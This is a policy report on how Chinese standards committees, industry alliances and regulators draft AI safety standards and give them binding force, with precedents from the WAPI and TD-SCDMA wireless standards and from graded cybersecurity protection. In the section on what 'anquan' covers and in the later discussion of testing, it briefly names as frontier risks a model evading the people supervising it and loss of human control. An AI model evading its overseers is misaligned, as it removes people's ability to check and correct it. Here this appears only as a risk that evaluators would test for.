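# How Chinese standards committees and industry alliances shape frontier AI safety practice

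## Who writes Chinese AI standards and what makes one binding

China has no comprehensive AI law. The government regulates AI through a few administrative rules on particular services, such as public chatbots, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. These are written specifications of, for example, what a developer must keep out of its training data, how it should test a model before release, and when an automated system must stop and wait for a human. Committees of officials, state research institutes and companies write them. Companies are legally required to follow only some standards, but a developer may be unable to open a service to the public without meeting one that is officially voluntary. Whether a standard is binding depends on its legal rank and, often more, on how regulators use it.

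### The bodies and who supervises them

The State Council, China's cabinet, heads the standards system. Under it, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) handles product quality, consumer protection and competition, and SAMR's Standardization Administration (SAC) manages national standards for the whole economy. In June 2026 the SAC opened work on a mandatory standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The notice, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), also covered heated cigarettes, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs.

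The SAC leaves drafting to technical committees. The most important one for AI safety is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In 2016 the lawyers Stratford and Luo described it as jointly supervised by the SAC and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet, data and public AI services. That August, the CAC, the SAC and the quality regulator of the day issued guidelines that made TC260 solely responsible for reviewing, approving and releasing national cybersecurity standards, according to Mondaq's *China releases guidelines to strengthen cybersecurity standardisation*.

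The CAC looks like the stronger of the two supervisors. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, and the programme for the committee's spring 2026 meeting lists him in both roles. SAMR sent the deputy head of a department. SESEC (2026), a project that follows Chinese standard-setting for European industry, attended the meeting and published the programme. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts TC260 among the organisations under the CAC. The CAC is also a Communist Party office, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the SAC's notice on the agent standard lists it under that name.

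A second national committee, SC42, writes general AI standards, including some on risk management and trustworthiness, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) hosts the secretariats of both committees, according to the American National Standards Institute's *China announces action plan for global AI governance* (2025).

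The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms and the technology industry. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and in 2017 led the founding of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). New America's *Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) called the alliance "pseudo-official" and listed Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among its 29 council vice-chairs. The AIIA has since gathered safety commitments from developers.

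In December 2024 MIIT set up a technical committee for AI, the ministry's first of its kind, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024). TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) reported that its 41 members included managers from the same four companies. By April 2026 more than 1,000 organisations had joined. The committee had issued 23 industry standards and was studying or preparing another 261, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*. The AIIA relays views between companies and the ministry.

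The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) belongs to neither chain. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its leaders credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear. It mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself, although several of its members did. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in September 2025 that a new China-backed international organisation would take over even the diplomatic role. CnAISDA matters to developers deciding which rules to obey mostly because of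 the people in it. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs WG9, the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026.

These bodies have overlapping remits. SC42 had produced more than 80 standards by mid-2025, and SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* raised the possibility that it would compete with MIIT's new committee. By April 2026, SESEC was describing an intensifying "standards race" inside China. When TC260 confirmed 17 new cybersecurity projects in February 2024, most of the technical specifications among them already had counterparts in the Ministry of Public Security's industry standards, and SESEC could not tell whether the new texts would absorb the old ones. When departments cannot agree, the SAC convenes a negotiation, and if that fails, the dispute goes to a coordination mechanism at the State Council.

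MIIT and the CAC do cooperate, and both signed the 2024 plan for AI standards that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*. But each has a reason to prefer its own committee. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was maintaining its influence through TC260. In April 2026 the CAC issued another set of rules, on human-like companion services, and it wants a TC260 standard to accompany them.

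### The ranks of document

The Standardization Law is the legal basis for this system. The national legislature's standing committee revised it in November 2017 by 148 votes to one, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China*, and the revision took effect on 1 January 2018. Before then, the government held most of the power to set standards. The revision let associations publish their own, though SESEC's *Standards and legislation in China* concluded that the state still had the leading role.

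Article 2 of the *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017, SESEC's English translation) divides standards into national, industry, local, social organisation (or "group") and enterprise standards. Only national standards can be mandatory. TC260's practice guides and technical documents rank below all of these because Article 2 does not list them.

| Document | Who issues it | Force on its own | Example |
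|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Companies must follow it | The AI-agent standard, in drafting since June 2026 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The SAC | Voluntary | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| Industry standard | A ministry, such as MIIT | Voluntary | MIIT's standards on embodied AI (robots) |
| Group standard | An association or alliance | Members follow it by agreement | Standards of the China Communications Standards Association |
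| Practice guide or technical document | TC260 itself | Voluntary | The February 2024 text on generative AI services |

Article 10 allows mandatory standards only to protect human health, the safety of life and property, national security, or the environment, or to meet the basic needs of economic and social management. These grounds are broad enough to cover AI. Lower-ranking standards may not set weaker requirements than mandatory ones.

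Breaching a mandatory standard has heavy consequences, while breaching other standards has almost no consequences. Under Article 25 of the Standardization Law, nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard. A company that does so is liable in civil law, the breach goes on its credit record, and in serious cases prosecutors can bring criminal charges. For administrative penalties, Article 37 refers the authorities to the statutes on product quality, import and export inspection and consumer protection, which legislators wrote with goods in mind. How well these statutes fit is much less clear for a language model that a company serves over the internet, or one that anyone can download, than for a physical product such as a wheelchair.

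### One standard from proposal to approval

GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic requirements for generative AI services, began as a low-ranking technical document that TC260 could issue without approval from the SAC. According to the front matter of CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, TC260 circulated a preliminary draft in October 2023 and published the finished document under its own name on 29 February 2024. The committee then began turning the text into a national standard, a process that takes longer and involves more people.

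SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022), a translation of SAMR rules in force since March 2023, sets out the procedure. Anyone, including a company or a private citizen, may propose a recommended standard to a technical committee. If the committee agrees, it passes the proposal to the responsible department for review and then applies to the SAC with a first draft. The SAC has an outside institution assess the proposal and opens it to public comment, generally for at least 30 days. If the SAC approves, it issues a project plan. A recommended standard is then due within 18 months and a mandatory one within 24, with extensions of up to six and twelve months respectively.

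A working group that must be "professional and broadly representative" drafts the standard. In TC260, a lead organisation runs the group. Under the committee's rules, which SESEC (2019) translated, the lead organisation must advertise for participants within 30 days, and only members of TC260's working groups may join. It calls a meeting at least every two months and circulates the draft a week beforehand. A participant whose delegates miss two meetings in a row loses its place, so a company that wants a say has to be a member and keep committing staff time.

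Membership is fairly open on those terms. WG9 had 89 member organisations in spring 2026, and SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* names the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens among them. The SAC's notice lists three drafting bodies for the mandatory agent standard: the state-owned carrier China Mobile, CESI, and the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT.

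Companies also try out the draft. On 28 April 2024, TC260's secretariat held a session to recruit firms for pilot trials of the generative AI standard and two related ones, according to SESEC. Public comment ran from 23 May to 22 July, the usual minimum of 60 days, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard basic requirements for security of generative artificial intelligence services*. After comments close, the committee meets to review the revised draft. Reviewers seek consensus, a vote needs three quarters to pass, and the drafters may not serve as reviewers.

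The state takes the last step by issuing the standard. SAMR and the SAC issued GB/T 45654 on 25 April 2025, fourteen months after the technical document. TC260 uploaded the full text only on 30 June, and the standard took effect on 1 November, according to the source note in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Mandatory standards are issued at a higher level, by the State Council or a body it authorises, and World Trade Organization rules also require China to notify them while the draft is open for comment.

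Companies therefore influence the wording, tests and feasibility of a standard, but have much less influence over whether it exists or is binding. For example, at the spring 2026 meeting, some participants objected to the agent standard on the grounds that "intelligent agent" had no settled definition, the technology was immature, and binding rules so early could hold back innovation. Three months later the SAC opened the project, still as a mandatory standard.

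### How a voluntary text comes to bind

A text can start with no legal force and acquire some later, by several routes.

The most straightforward way to make a standard binding is to cite it. A law or a regulator's rule can name the standard or tell companies in general terms to meet the relevant national standards. The rule then creates the duty, and the committee's standard defines what companies must do to meet it. Regulators sometimes plan a rule and a standard together. The CAC published draft rules on human-like companion services in December 2025, with a mandatory standard to be developed alongside them. The final rules came out in April 2026. WG9's leaders expect the standard, heavily revised to match the rules, in April 2027, which would leave companies with the rules but no specification for about a year.

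A regulator can also use a standard as the test for entering a market. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, explains in its survey of Chinese rules that providers of generative AI must undergo a security assessment as part of filing with the authorities before they open a service to the public. Such rules give little detail on how to carry out the assessment. GB/T 45654, SAMR's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), provides that detail. The Chinese original has five pages of requirements and a thirteen-page annex on assessment methods. Providers may be legally free to ignore the standard, but they still have to complete the assessment.

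Even a practice guide can serve this purpose. The CAC has proposed a cybersecurity label for internet-connected products, starting with home cameras, and the tests for it are based on a TC260 practice guide that was still a draft in March 2026. Only afterwards did TC260 take up a proposal to turn the guide into a national standard. TC260 appears to take practice guides seriously. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines* reports that it adopted rules for drafting and managing them in October 2024.

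Certification is a milder way to make a standard binding. *Application of Network Data Processing Security Requirements in the Field of Data Security Certification* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommended data security standard that companies found hard to apply until a certification scheme gave them a procedure. Under the scheme, companies build the controls, assess themselves, submit to an outside assessor and make improvements. Cheng, Chen and colleagues report success, but they work for CESI, CNCERT and the certification centre, so they have an interest in the scheme's reputation.

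Regulators can also use a voluntary standard during inspections. A statute may require "necessary" security measures without listing any. An official who has to decide whether a company took them needs something to compare against, and the national standard is the obvious choice. The standard is still not law, but a company that did something else has to persuade the official that its own method was as good.

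A buyer can make a standard binding by writing it into a tender or supply agreement, so that failing to meet it is a breach of contract. One of WG9's proposals in spring 2026 was a security specification for large models in government use, which would give public buyers a text to cite. A developer can also make a voluntary standard binding on itself by declaring that it complies. Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, and Article 36 makes a company liable in civil law if its product falls short of the standard it disclosed.

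Last, a court may use a standard as evidence of due care. If a user sues over harm from a model, the judge may ask what a careful developer would have done and could look to a published national standard for the answer. This is the weakest of the routes. Article 36 imposes liability for failing to meet mandatory standards and those a company has disclosed. Any other recommended standard can inform the judge's view of what was reasonable but does not settle it.

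Issuing a standard through these formal routes does not guarantee that anyone enforces it. In its introduction to the final version of GB/T 45654, CSET wrote that it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese developers replace their models.

### What "anquan" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so an English title can obscure which of them a document is about. GB/T 45654 uses "security" in its own English title, but CSET's translators chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, while "security" would suggest deliberate abuse or sabotage.

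According to CSET's introduction to its translation of a TC260 draft on data labelling (marking up examples for a model to learn from), the draft's idea of *anquan* covers physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. Such censorship is part of content security, which means keeping illegal or politically forbidden material out of a service's output. Frontier AI risk, by contrast, is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general models, such as help with weapons, automated cyberattacks or loss of human control.

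Content security and frontier risk call for different tests. To check content security, an evaluator asks a model sensitive questions and counts the unacceptable answers. To check for frontier risk, the evaluator has to find out whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, break into a defended network, or evade the people supervising it. A model could decline every question about Chinese politics and still be very good at breaking into networks.

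Sheehan and Singer judge that control of politically sensitive content has so far been "the core driver" of China's binding AI regulation. They found that the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding TC260 document from September 2025, covers weapons misuse and loss of control at some length. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

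Because of this ambiguity, commentators can disagree about the same standard. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654 as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, which introduced the 2024 draft, judged that the draft was mainly about preventing output the Party finds objectionable. How relevant the thresholds are to frontier risk depends on what they count, so settling the disagreement requires examining the test items.

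### Five questions for any one document

Developers can't learn most of what they need to know about a document from its rank or from the word *anquan* in its title. Five questions cover the rest.

1. Who is covered? A rule for services open to the public may miss a model that a company uses only in-house, or one that it releases for download.
2. What triggers a check? It could be a launch, a complaint, a serious incident or a date in the calendar, and a text with no trigger relies on goodwill.
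3. Who checks? A regulator, a state institute such as CAICT, a commercial laboratory and the developer itself have different access to the model and different reasons to find fault with it.
4. What is the sanction? Refusal of market entry can hurt a company more than a fine, and for a voluntary pledge the only cost may be embarrassment.
5. Are severe risks included? A strictly enforced standard that tests only for forbidden content does nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

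## Telecoms precedents: the WAPI and TD-SCDMA wireless standards

In the 2000s the Chinese government backed two home-grown wireless standards. WAPI was a security protocol for wireless computer networks, an alternative to the one in Wi-Fi. TD-SCDMA was a technology for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks. The government made WAPI mandatory in 2003 but gave up the requirement within a year, under pressure from the United States. From 2009 it got WAPI into phones by refusing to approve Wi-Fi handsets without it. The government told the largest state-owned operator to build a TD-SCDMA network, but never made that standard mandatory for the whole industry.

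### The WAPI mandate and its suspension

Wi-Fi equipment follows 802.11, a family of standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional association. The first Wi-Fi encryption was easy to break, and a Chinese group called BWIPS designed WAPI to fix this. Under WAPI, a central server verifies both the user's device and the wireless access point before the two connect.

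In May 2003 China issued two mandatory national standards that required WAPI in all wireless network equipment, imported or domestic, from 1 December. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2013) reported that China never notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the standards. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004) says that in November China moved the deadline to June 2004. Rollins worked for an American industry group that lobbied against the policy.

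Foreign companies objected most to the licensing. The government released the encryption algorithm to only 11 Chinese companies, including Huawei and Legend (now Lenovo). A foreign manufacturer had to pay to produce its equipment with one of them and hand over technical specifications, sometimes to a competitor. In January 2004, a spokeswoman for the state encryption committee said that Chinese companies could license WAPI for free, while existing regulations barred foreign ones from the encryption technology altogether. The list had by then grown to about 20 companies, according to IT World Canada's *China grants WLAN technology rights to more companies*. It later reached 24, and the same companies were to certify that products complied, according to the South China Morning Post's *Wapi standard applies to all companies*.

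The Consortium Standards Bulletin reported in May 2004 that Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom had each announced they would stop selling the affected products in China after 31 May. In March, the US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative had written jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers, objecting that China would be the only country to impose a specific encryption standard on consumers and that forcing foreign suppliers to share technology appeared to break its WTO commitments. Vice President Cheney raised the matter in April. On 21 April, Vice-Premier Wu Yi announced an indefinite delay. According to USTR, China also agreed to revise WAPI in response to foreign comments and to submit it to international standards bodies.

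The legal case against WAPI, which Cromer set out in *China's WAPI Policy* (2005), depended on the standard being mandatory. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government must base a technical regulation on the relevant international standard, if there is one, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A document counts as a technical regulation only if compliance is compulsory, so this rule would not have applied to a voluntary standard. China could have argued that Wi-Fi was too insecure. Cromer suggested replying that the rest of the world considered Wi-Fi secure enough and that it was unclear whether WAPI was any more secure. The licensing was harder still to defend, because the government could have licensed the algorithm to every manufacturer on equal terms.

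China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. In October 2005 it submitted a revised version to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members voted on it alongside 802.11i, the IEEE's improved security standard. In March 2006, 86 percent of members supported 802.11i and 22 percent supported WAPI, according to InformationWeek. Members could vote for both. Some objected that WAPI's development had been relatively closed and that China had not disclosed all of the security algorithms. This secrecy had given the chosen companies an advantage in China.

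BWIPS accused the IEEE of "dirty tricks" and called the result of the vote unfair. Before the vote closed, an official of China's national standards body had said the outcome would not affect WAPI's use in China, according to *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused, and Intel is "Mute"*. The industry ministry backed a new WAPI alliance with 22 members, including Lenovo, Huawei and the four big telecoms operators. Analysts expected WAPI to remain a niche technology for government offices.

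### How WAPI got into phones

Every mobile phone sold in China needs approval from MIIT, the industry ministry. Until 2009 the ministry had never approved one that could connect to a wireless local network, so foreign manufacturers switched off Wi-Fi in the models they sold there. Analysts told IT World Canada in 2009 that the ministry had withheld approval because Wi-Fi let customers get online or make calls without paying an operator, and because the government wanted to promote WAPI.

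In 2009 the operators were launching 3G services and wanted smartphones to sell with them. MIIT set up a process for approving phones with wireless networking. In September its officials told their American counterparts that they would approve Wi-Fi phones only if the phones also supported WAPI. They acknowledged that this requirement was unwritten. USTR objected that China had not notified it to the WTO. But this time there was no written rule to suspend, and the ministry was still applying the requirement in 2011.

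China Unicom, then the only operator licensed to sell the iPhone, disabled Wi-Fi on the first batch, China Daily (2010) reported. By April 2010, regulators had approved the radio frequencies of a new Apple phone, apparently an iPhone, that supported WAPI. MacRumors' *Apple Continues to Make Progress on Chinese Wi-Fi-Capable iPhone* (2010) noted that Apple still needed a network access licence, the final permission to sell the phone. Motorola had released two phones that supported both Wi-Fi and WAPI in 2009.

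Device approval is probably a stronger tool than a mandatory standard, since a manufacturer can't sell a phone while it argues about the rule. But MIIT was also asking for much less than the government had in 2003. Phones could keep Wi-Fi alongside WAPI, and China had declassified WAPI's encryption algorithm in January 2006. A Motorola employee told China Daily that adding WAPI was cheap and took only a software update. Apple and Motorola might have fought harder against a rule that made them share designs with a competitor.

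In 2009 the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom also began requiring WAPI in all the wireless network equipment they bought. Mark Natkin, a telecoms consultant in Beijing, thought the government was behind this, because operators usually choose mature technology unless asked to do otherwise.

Few people used WAPI, even after manufacturers built it into phones. In 2009, customers in Chinese coffee shops still connected their laptops almost entirely by Wi-Fi. The ministry could check whether a phone supported WAPI, but support cost manufacturers little and gave owners no reason to switch.

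Outsiders also can't be sure what an unwritten rule covers. ECIPE, a European trade-policy institute, lists WAPI in its trade-barrier database as required in all wireless equipment since 2009. USTR described a narrower rule that applied to phones and similar handheld devices.

### TD-SCDMA and China Mobile

China developed TD-SCDMA largely for industrial reasons. Protectionist policies had helped its phone makers capture 55 percent of the domestic market by 2003, but these companies then lost ground to foreign brands. Marukawa (2014) reports in *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* that the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor, concluded that Chinese companies needed to control the core technology. A research institute under the ministry developed TD-SCDMA, partly from technology by the German company Siemens. A TD-SCDMA phone sends and receives on the same frequency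 in alternating time slots, whereas its two main rivals, W-CDMA and CDMA2000, use a separate frequency for each direction.

The ministry first set up a fund of 700 million yuan for an alliance of Chinese manufacturers, who passed the money on as licence fees to Datang, the state-owned company in charge of the technology. In 2002 it reserved 155 MHz of radio spectrum for TD-SCDMA and 180 MHz for the two foreign standards combined. It also refused to license any 3G service until TD-SCDMA was ready, so it issued no licences until January 2009, eight years after the first commercial W-CDMA service elsewhere.

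The ministry then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, which had more than 70 percent of the country's second-generation (2G) subscribers. China Mobile preferred W-CDMA, which shared much of its core network with the company's existing GSM system. The ministry refused, and gave W-CDMA to China Unicom and CDMA2000 to China Telecom.

American pressure achieved much less on TD-SCDMA than it had on WAPI. At the same April 2004 meeting that ended the WAPI mandate, China promised to let operators choose their own 3G technology. It repeated the promise in April 2006, two months after declaring TD-SCDMA a national standard, and made a similar one in December 2010. China licensed all three 3G technologies, so foreign equipment makers kept a large part of the market, but China Mobile could not choose which one to use. In November 2013 the government issued its first fourth-generation (4G) licences only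 for TD-LTE, the 4G version it favoured. USTR complained that this was not neutral either.

Marukawa compiled the operators' subscriber figures, in millions. The last column gives TD-SCDMA's share of the three.

| End of | China Mobile (TD-SCDMA) | China Unicom (W-CDMA) | China Telecom (CDMA2000) | TD-SCDMA share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 33% |
| 2010 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 44% |
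| 2011 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 36.3 | 40% |
| 2012 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 38% |
| 2013 | 191.6 | 122.6 | 103.1 | 46% |

China Mobile had the most 3G customers from 2010, but its share of the 3G market was far smaller than its share of 2G. Marukawa blames a shortage of phones compatible with its 3G network, while rivals had plenty for theirs. According to GSMA Intelligence, China Mobile took 14 quarters to move a tenth of its 2G connections to 3G. The iPhone and news of the coming 4G network may partly explain the jump in 2013.

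Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put China Mobile's total investment in TD-SCDMA at about 200 billion yuan, including more than 188 billion for the network itself. That is roughly 1,000 yuan for every subscriber the network had at the end of 2013. By 2014 the company was reportedly cutting back expansion of the network in favour of 4G.

### What the investment bought for 4G and 5G

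TD-LTE did far better. China Mobile planned to have 500,000 4G base stations by the end of 2014 and built 720,000, according to The Fast Mode. TeleGeography's *4G Breaks Through That Great Chinese Wall* reported that China Mobile's 4G subscribers rose from an estimated 45,000 in December 2013 to 90.1 million a year later and 428.5 million by mid-2016. Foreign operators also adopted TD-LTE, and 23 operators in 18 countries were using it by October 2013.

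TD-SCDMA's contribution to this is debatable. TD-LTE also uses alternating time slots, and Marukawa treats it as a faster successor to TD-SCDMA. On a generous view, the 200 billion yuan paid for experience that China Mobile and its suppliers used in 4G. Many 5G networks also use alternating time slots in their main frequency bands, so some of that experience probably carried over again. But a later study, *TD-SCDMA, LTE-TDD, and China Mobile*, calls TD-SCDMA a failure and attributes this partly to poor coordination among the technology's suppliers.

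Marukawa doubts that owning a standard was still worth much by then. China Mobile's 4G phones worked on five kinds of network, so customers could use foreign networks wherever TD-LTE was missing. Phone makers could support several standards cheaply, and patent holders could no longer charge high fees. Apple was outselling Nokia, even though Nokia had been central to several of these standards and Apple had helped create none. If Marukawa is right, the government got China Mobile to adopt the standard but overestimated the benefit to Chinese industry.

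### Informal requirements after WAPI

The government continued to use informal requirements in 4G. According to American companies, MIIT informally announced in early 2012 that TD-LTE networks could use only Chinese encryption algorithms, such as ZUC. After US objections, China promised in December 2012 not to mandate any particular algorithm. According to USTR's *2015 Section 1377 Report*, it was unclear whether MIIT had kept the promise, because of what state-owned operators were demanding from their suppliers.

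Something similar happened in 2007, when China proposed compulsory testing and certification for 13 types of information security product. After complaints from the United States and other WTO members, it delayed the scheme and limited it to products sold to government agencies. Foreign governments could often get a general mandate withdrawn or narrowed, but they had much less success in controlling what the Chinese state bought or told its own companies to buy.

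### How far the comparison holds for AI safety

A generative AI service needs a filing before launch, much as a phone needs approval, so the CAC can use the filing to enforce a voluntary standard, as MIIT did with WAPI. But a developer can change a model after approval much more easily than a manufacturer can change a phone's hardware, and a model released only for download may not need a filing. A developer could also add whatever safety feature the regulator tests for and then make little use of it, as happened with WAPI in phones.

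The comparison is weakest on commercial incentives. WAPI and TD-SCDMA were interoperability standards, which let different companies' equipment work together and become more valuable as more people use them. They also favored particular companies. The chosen licensees stood to earn money from WAPI, and Datang collected fees for TD-SCDMA. No developer would profit similarly from a standard that requires testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The tests need scarce experts, a bad result could delay a release, and most of the benefit goes to the public. A developer that tests thoroughly while its competitors don't may also lose customers. So there is less reason to expect an industry alliance to lobby for strict tests of severe risks than there was to expect one to lobby for WAPI.

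MIIT's success in making Apple add a cheap protocol is therefore weak evidence that a regulator could impose an expensive test. TD-SCDMA is better evidence of what the state can impose, because it cost China Mobile a great deal and the company had wanted a different standard. But the state owned China Mobile, whereas China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies, and the government cannot assign them a technology in the same way.

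Trade pressure would probably matter less for AI safety than it did for WAPI. A Chinese standard for language models would fall mainly on Chinese developers, who cannot ask the US trade representative to intervene. The strongest legal argument against WAPI would also be weak here, because there is not yet a settled international standard for testing models for severe risks. Trade pressure could matter more for rules on AI agents, because foreign software and industrial companies sell products in China that may include agents. For most other standards, the pressure to weaken the text is likely to come from Chinese companies and from officials who want them to grow. It will be much harder to see than the pressure over WAPI, which included a letter from three members of the US cabinet.

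AI standards arguably have industrial backers as well. In the WAPI dispute, officials and engineers treated security and industrial policy as linked. In China Daily's *Call to back WAPI standard* (2005), Shen Changxiang of the Chinese Academy of Engineering urged the government to implement WAPI quickly for both reasons. An American industry representative in Beijing thought the security argument was mostly cover for promoting certain Chinese companies. In AI, a large developer may welcome tests that it already passes and smaller rivals can't afford, and the institutes that test models get more work from each new test. AI agents also have to communicate with one another and with other companies' software, so a standard for them could favor some companies over others, as a wireless protocol can. China Mobile, which had to build the TD-SCDMA network, is now helping to draft the agent standard.

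These motives are plausible and weaken the contrast with telecoms, although there is much less direct evidence of them in AI than there was for WAPI. They would also create more support for some requirements than for others. A company can profit from a standard for how agents identify themselves or from a certificate that government buyers ask for. It is harder to see who, apart from the testing laboratories, would profit from a test of whether a model evades human control. Support for such tests would have to come mainly from officials and researchers worried about the risk itself.

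## Cybersecurity precedents: graded protection and the personal information specification

Cybersecurity rules are a closer precedent for AI safety than wireless standards, because they make companies pay for protection and outside testing that earn no licence fees and attract few customers. Two recommended cybersecurity standards came to bind companies in practice. Graded protection, also called the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), sorts computer systems into five levels and requires more security at each higher level. It has been a statutory duty since 2017, and companies meet it by following the first standard, GB/T 22239. Regulators used the other, the personal information specification GB/T 35273, to judge mobile apps before the legislature wrote parts of it into a statute in 2021.

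### From the 1994 regulation to the 2019 standard

In 1994 the State Council issued a regulation that required graded protection of computer systems. It left the levels and procedures to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the ministry took thirteen years to settle them. The *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System* (2004) were one intermediate step, and trial measures followed in 2006. The ministry and three other bodies issued the full measures, the *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007), in June 2007. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology rules, translated both the 2004 opinions and the 2007 measures into English.

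The 2007 measures created the whole procedure but had weak penalties. A company that failed to register or test a system at level 3 or above was ordered to fix the problem by a deadline. If it missed the deadline, it got a warning, and the police reported the company to the government department above it. The measures set no fines of their own, although other laws could apply if a breach caused serious harm.

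The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, applies to every "network operator", a term broad enough to include almost any company that runs a website or an internal network. Article 21, now Article 23, requires operators to follow the graded protection system. Its general duties, reproduced in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)*, include putting someone in charge of security, defending against viruses and intrusions, keeping network logs for at least six months, and taking measures such as backing up and encrypting important data.

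These duties are too general to test, and the article does not name GB/T 22239. But the 2007 measures require operators to build their security according to the "Basic Requirements", which became GB/T 22239 in 2008. The standard is still officially classified as recommended.

The standard has also changed faster than the rules above it. The SAC published a new version on 10 May 2019, effective 1 December, according to Protiviti's *Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0* (2022). The Ministry of Public Security had released a draft regulation in June 2018 to update the 2007 measures. Inside Privacy's *China Released Core National Standards Updating Mandatory Cybersecurity Requirements* treats the draft and the new standards as layers of one framework, "MLPS 2.0". Yet the National Energy Administration's rules for the power industry, *电力行业网络安全等级保护管理办法* (2022), still cited the 2007 measures as a basis.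 In effect, a standards committee had updated what the law requires of companies while the regulation was still pending. TC260 could do the same for AI by revising a standard that regulators already use.

The police ministry's scheme was already a decade old when the Cybersecurity Law put the CAC in charge of coordinating the field, which caused some friction between the two. DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) described this as a "core tension" in the regime. As a result, an AI developer answers to the police for the security of its servers and to the CAC for its chatbot.

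### One system from grading to retest

Suppose a company runs a website where patients book hospital appointments. It starts by grading the system itself, according to the harm that would follow if someone destroyed it. The 2007 measures set the levels and intervals below. (TC260's draft scale for AI risks also has five levels.)

| Level | Harm if the system is destroyed | Outside test | Official supervision |
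|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm to the rights of individuals or organisations | No set interval | None specified |
| 2 | Serious harm to those rights, or harm to social order or the public interest | No set interval | Guidance |
| 3 | Serious harm to social order or the public interest, or harm to national security | At least yearly | Police inspection at least yearly |
| 4 | Especially serious harm to social order or the public interest, or serious harm to national security | At least every six months | Police inspection at least every six months |
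| 5 | Especially serious harm to national security | Special requirements | Inspection by a body the state appoints |

Losing the booking system could seriously harm the public interest across a whole province, which would put the system at level 3. But the company has a reason to argue for level 2, where it would avoid the yearly test and inspection, as well as the penalties in the 2007 measures, which apply only from level 3 upwards. Other people therefore check the grade. According to Nanchang University's guide to the procedure, experts first review the company's choice, then the government department responsible for the sector approves it, and finally the police examine it. The 2007 measures required a national expert committee only for level 4 and above.

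The company then files the system with the city police. It must file a new system within 30 days after the system starts running, so the scheme does not keep an insecure system offline the way the CAC's filing can keep a chatbot off the market. At level 3, the company must submit a network diagram, its security rules, a list of its security products and a test report showing that the system meets the requirements for that level. The police have ten working days to issue a certificate or return the papers for correction.

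Like WAPI, graded protection combined security with industrial policy. From level 3 upwards, the company also has to buy security products from Chinese-owned makers whose core technology uses Chinese intellectual property. Foreign companies complained that the regime was reducing their market share, according to the US-China Business Council's *The 5 Levels of Information Security in China*.

The company chooses and pays its own testing laboratory. Under the 2007 measures, the laboratory must be Chinese-owned, employ only Chinese citizens and have at least two years' experience. It also needs a licence. Xihua University's *等保测评及商用密码应用安全性评估服务采购方案* required bidders to hold a certificate from the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute.

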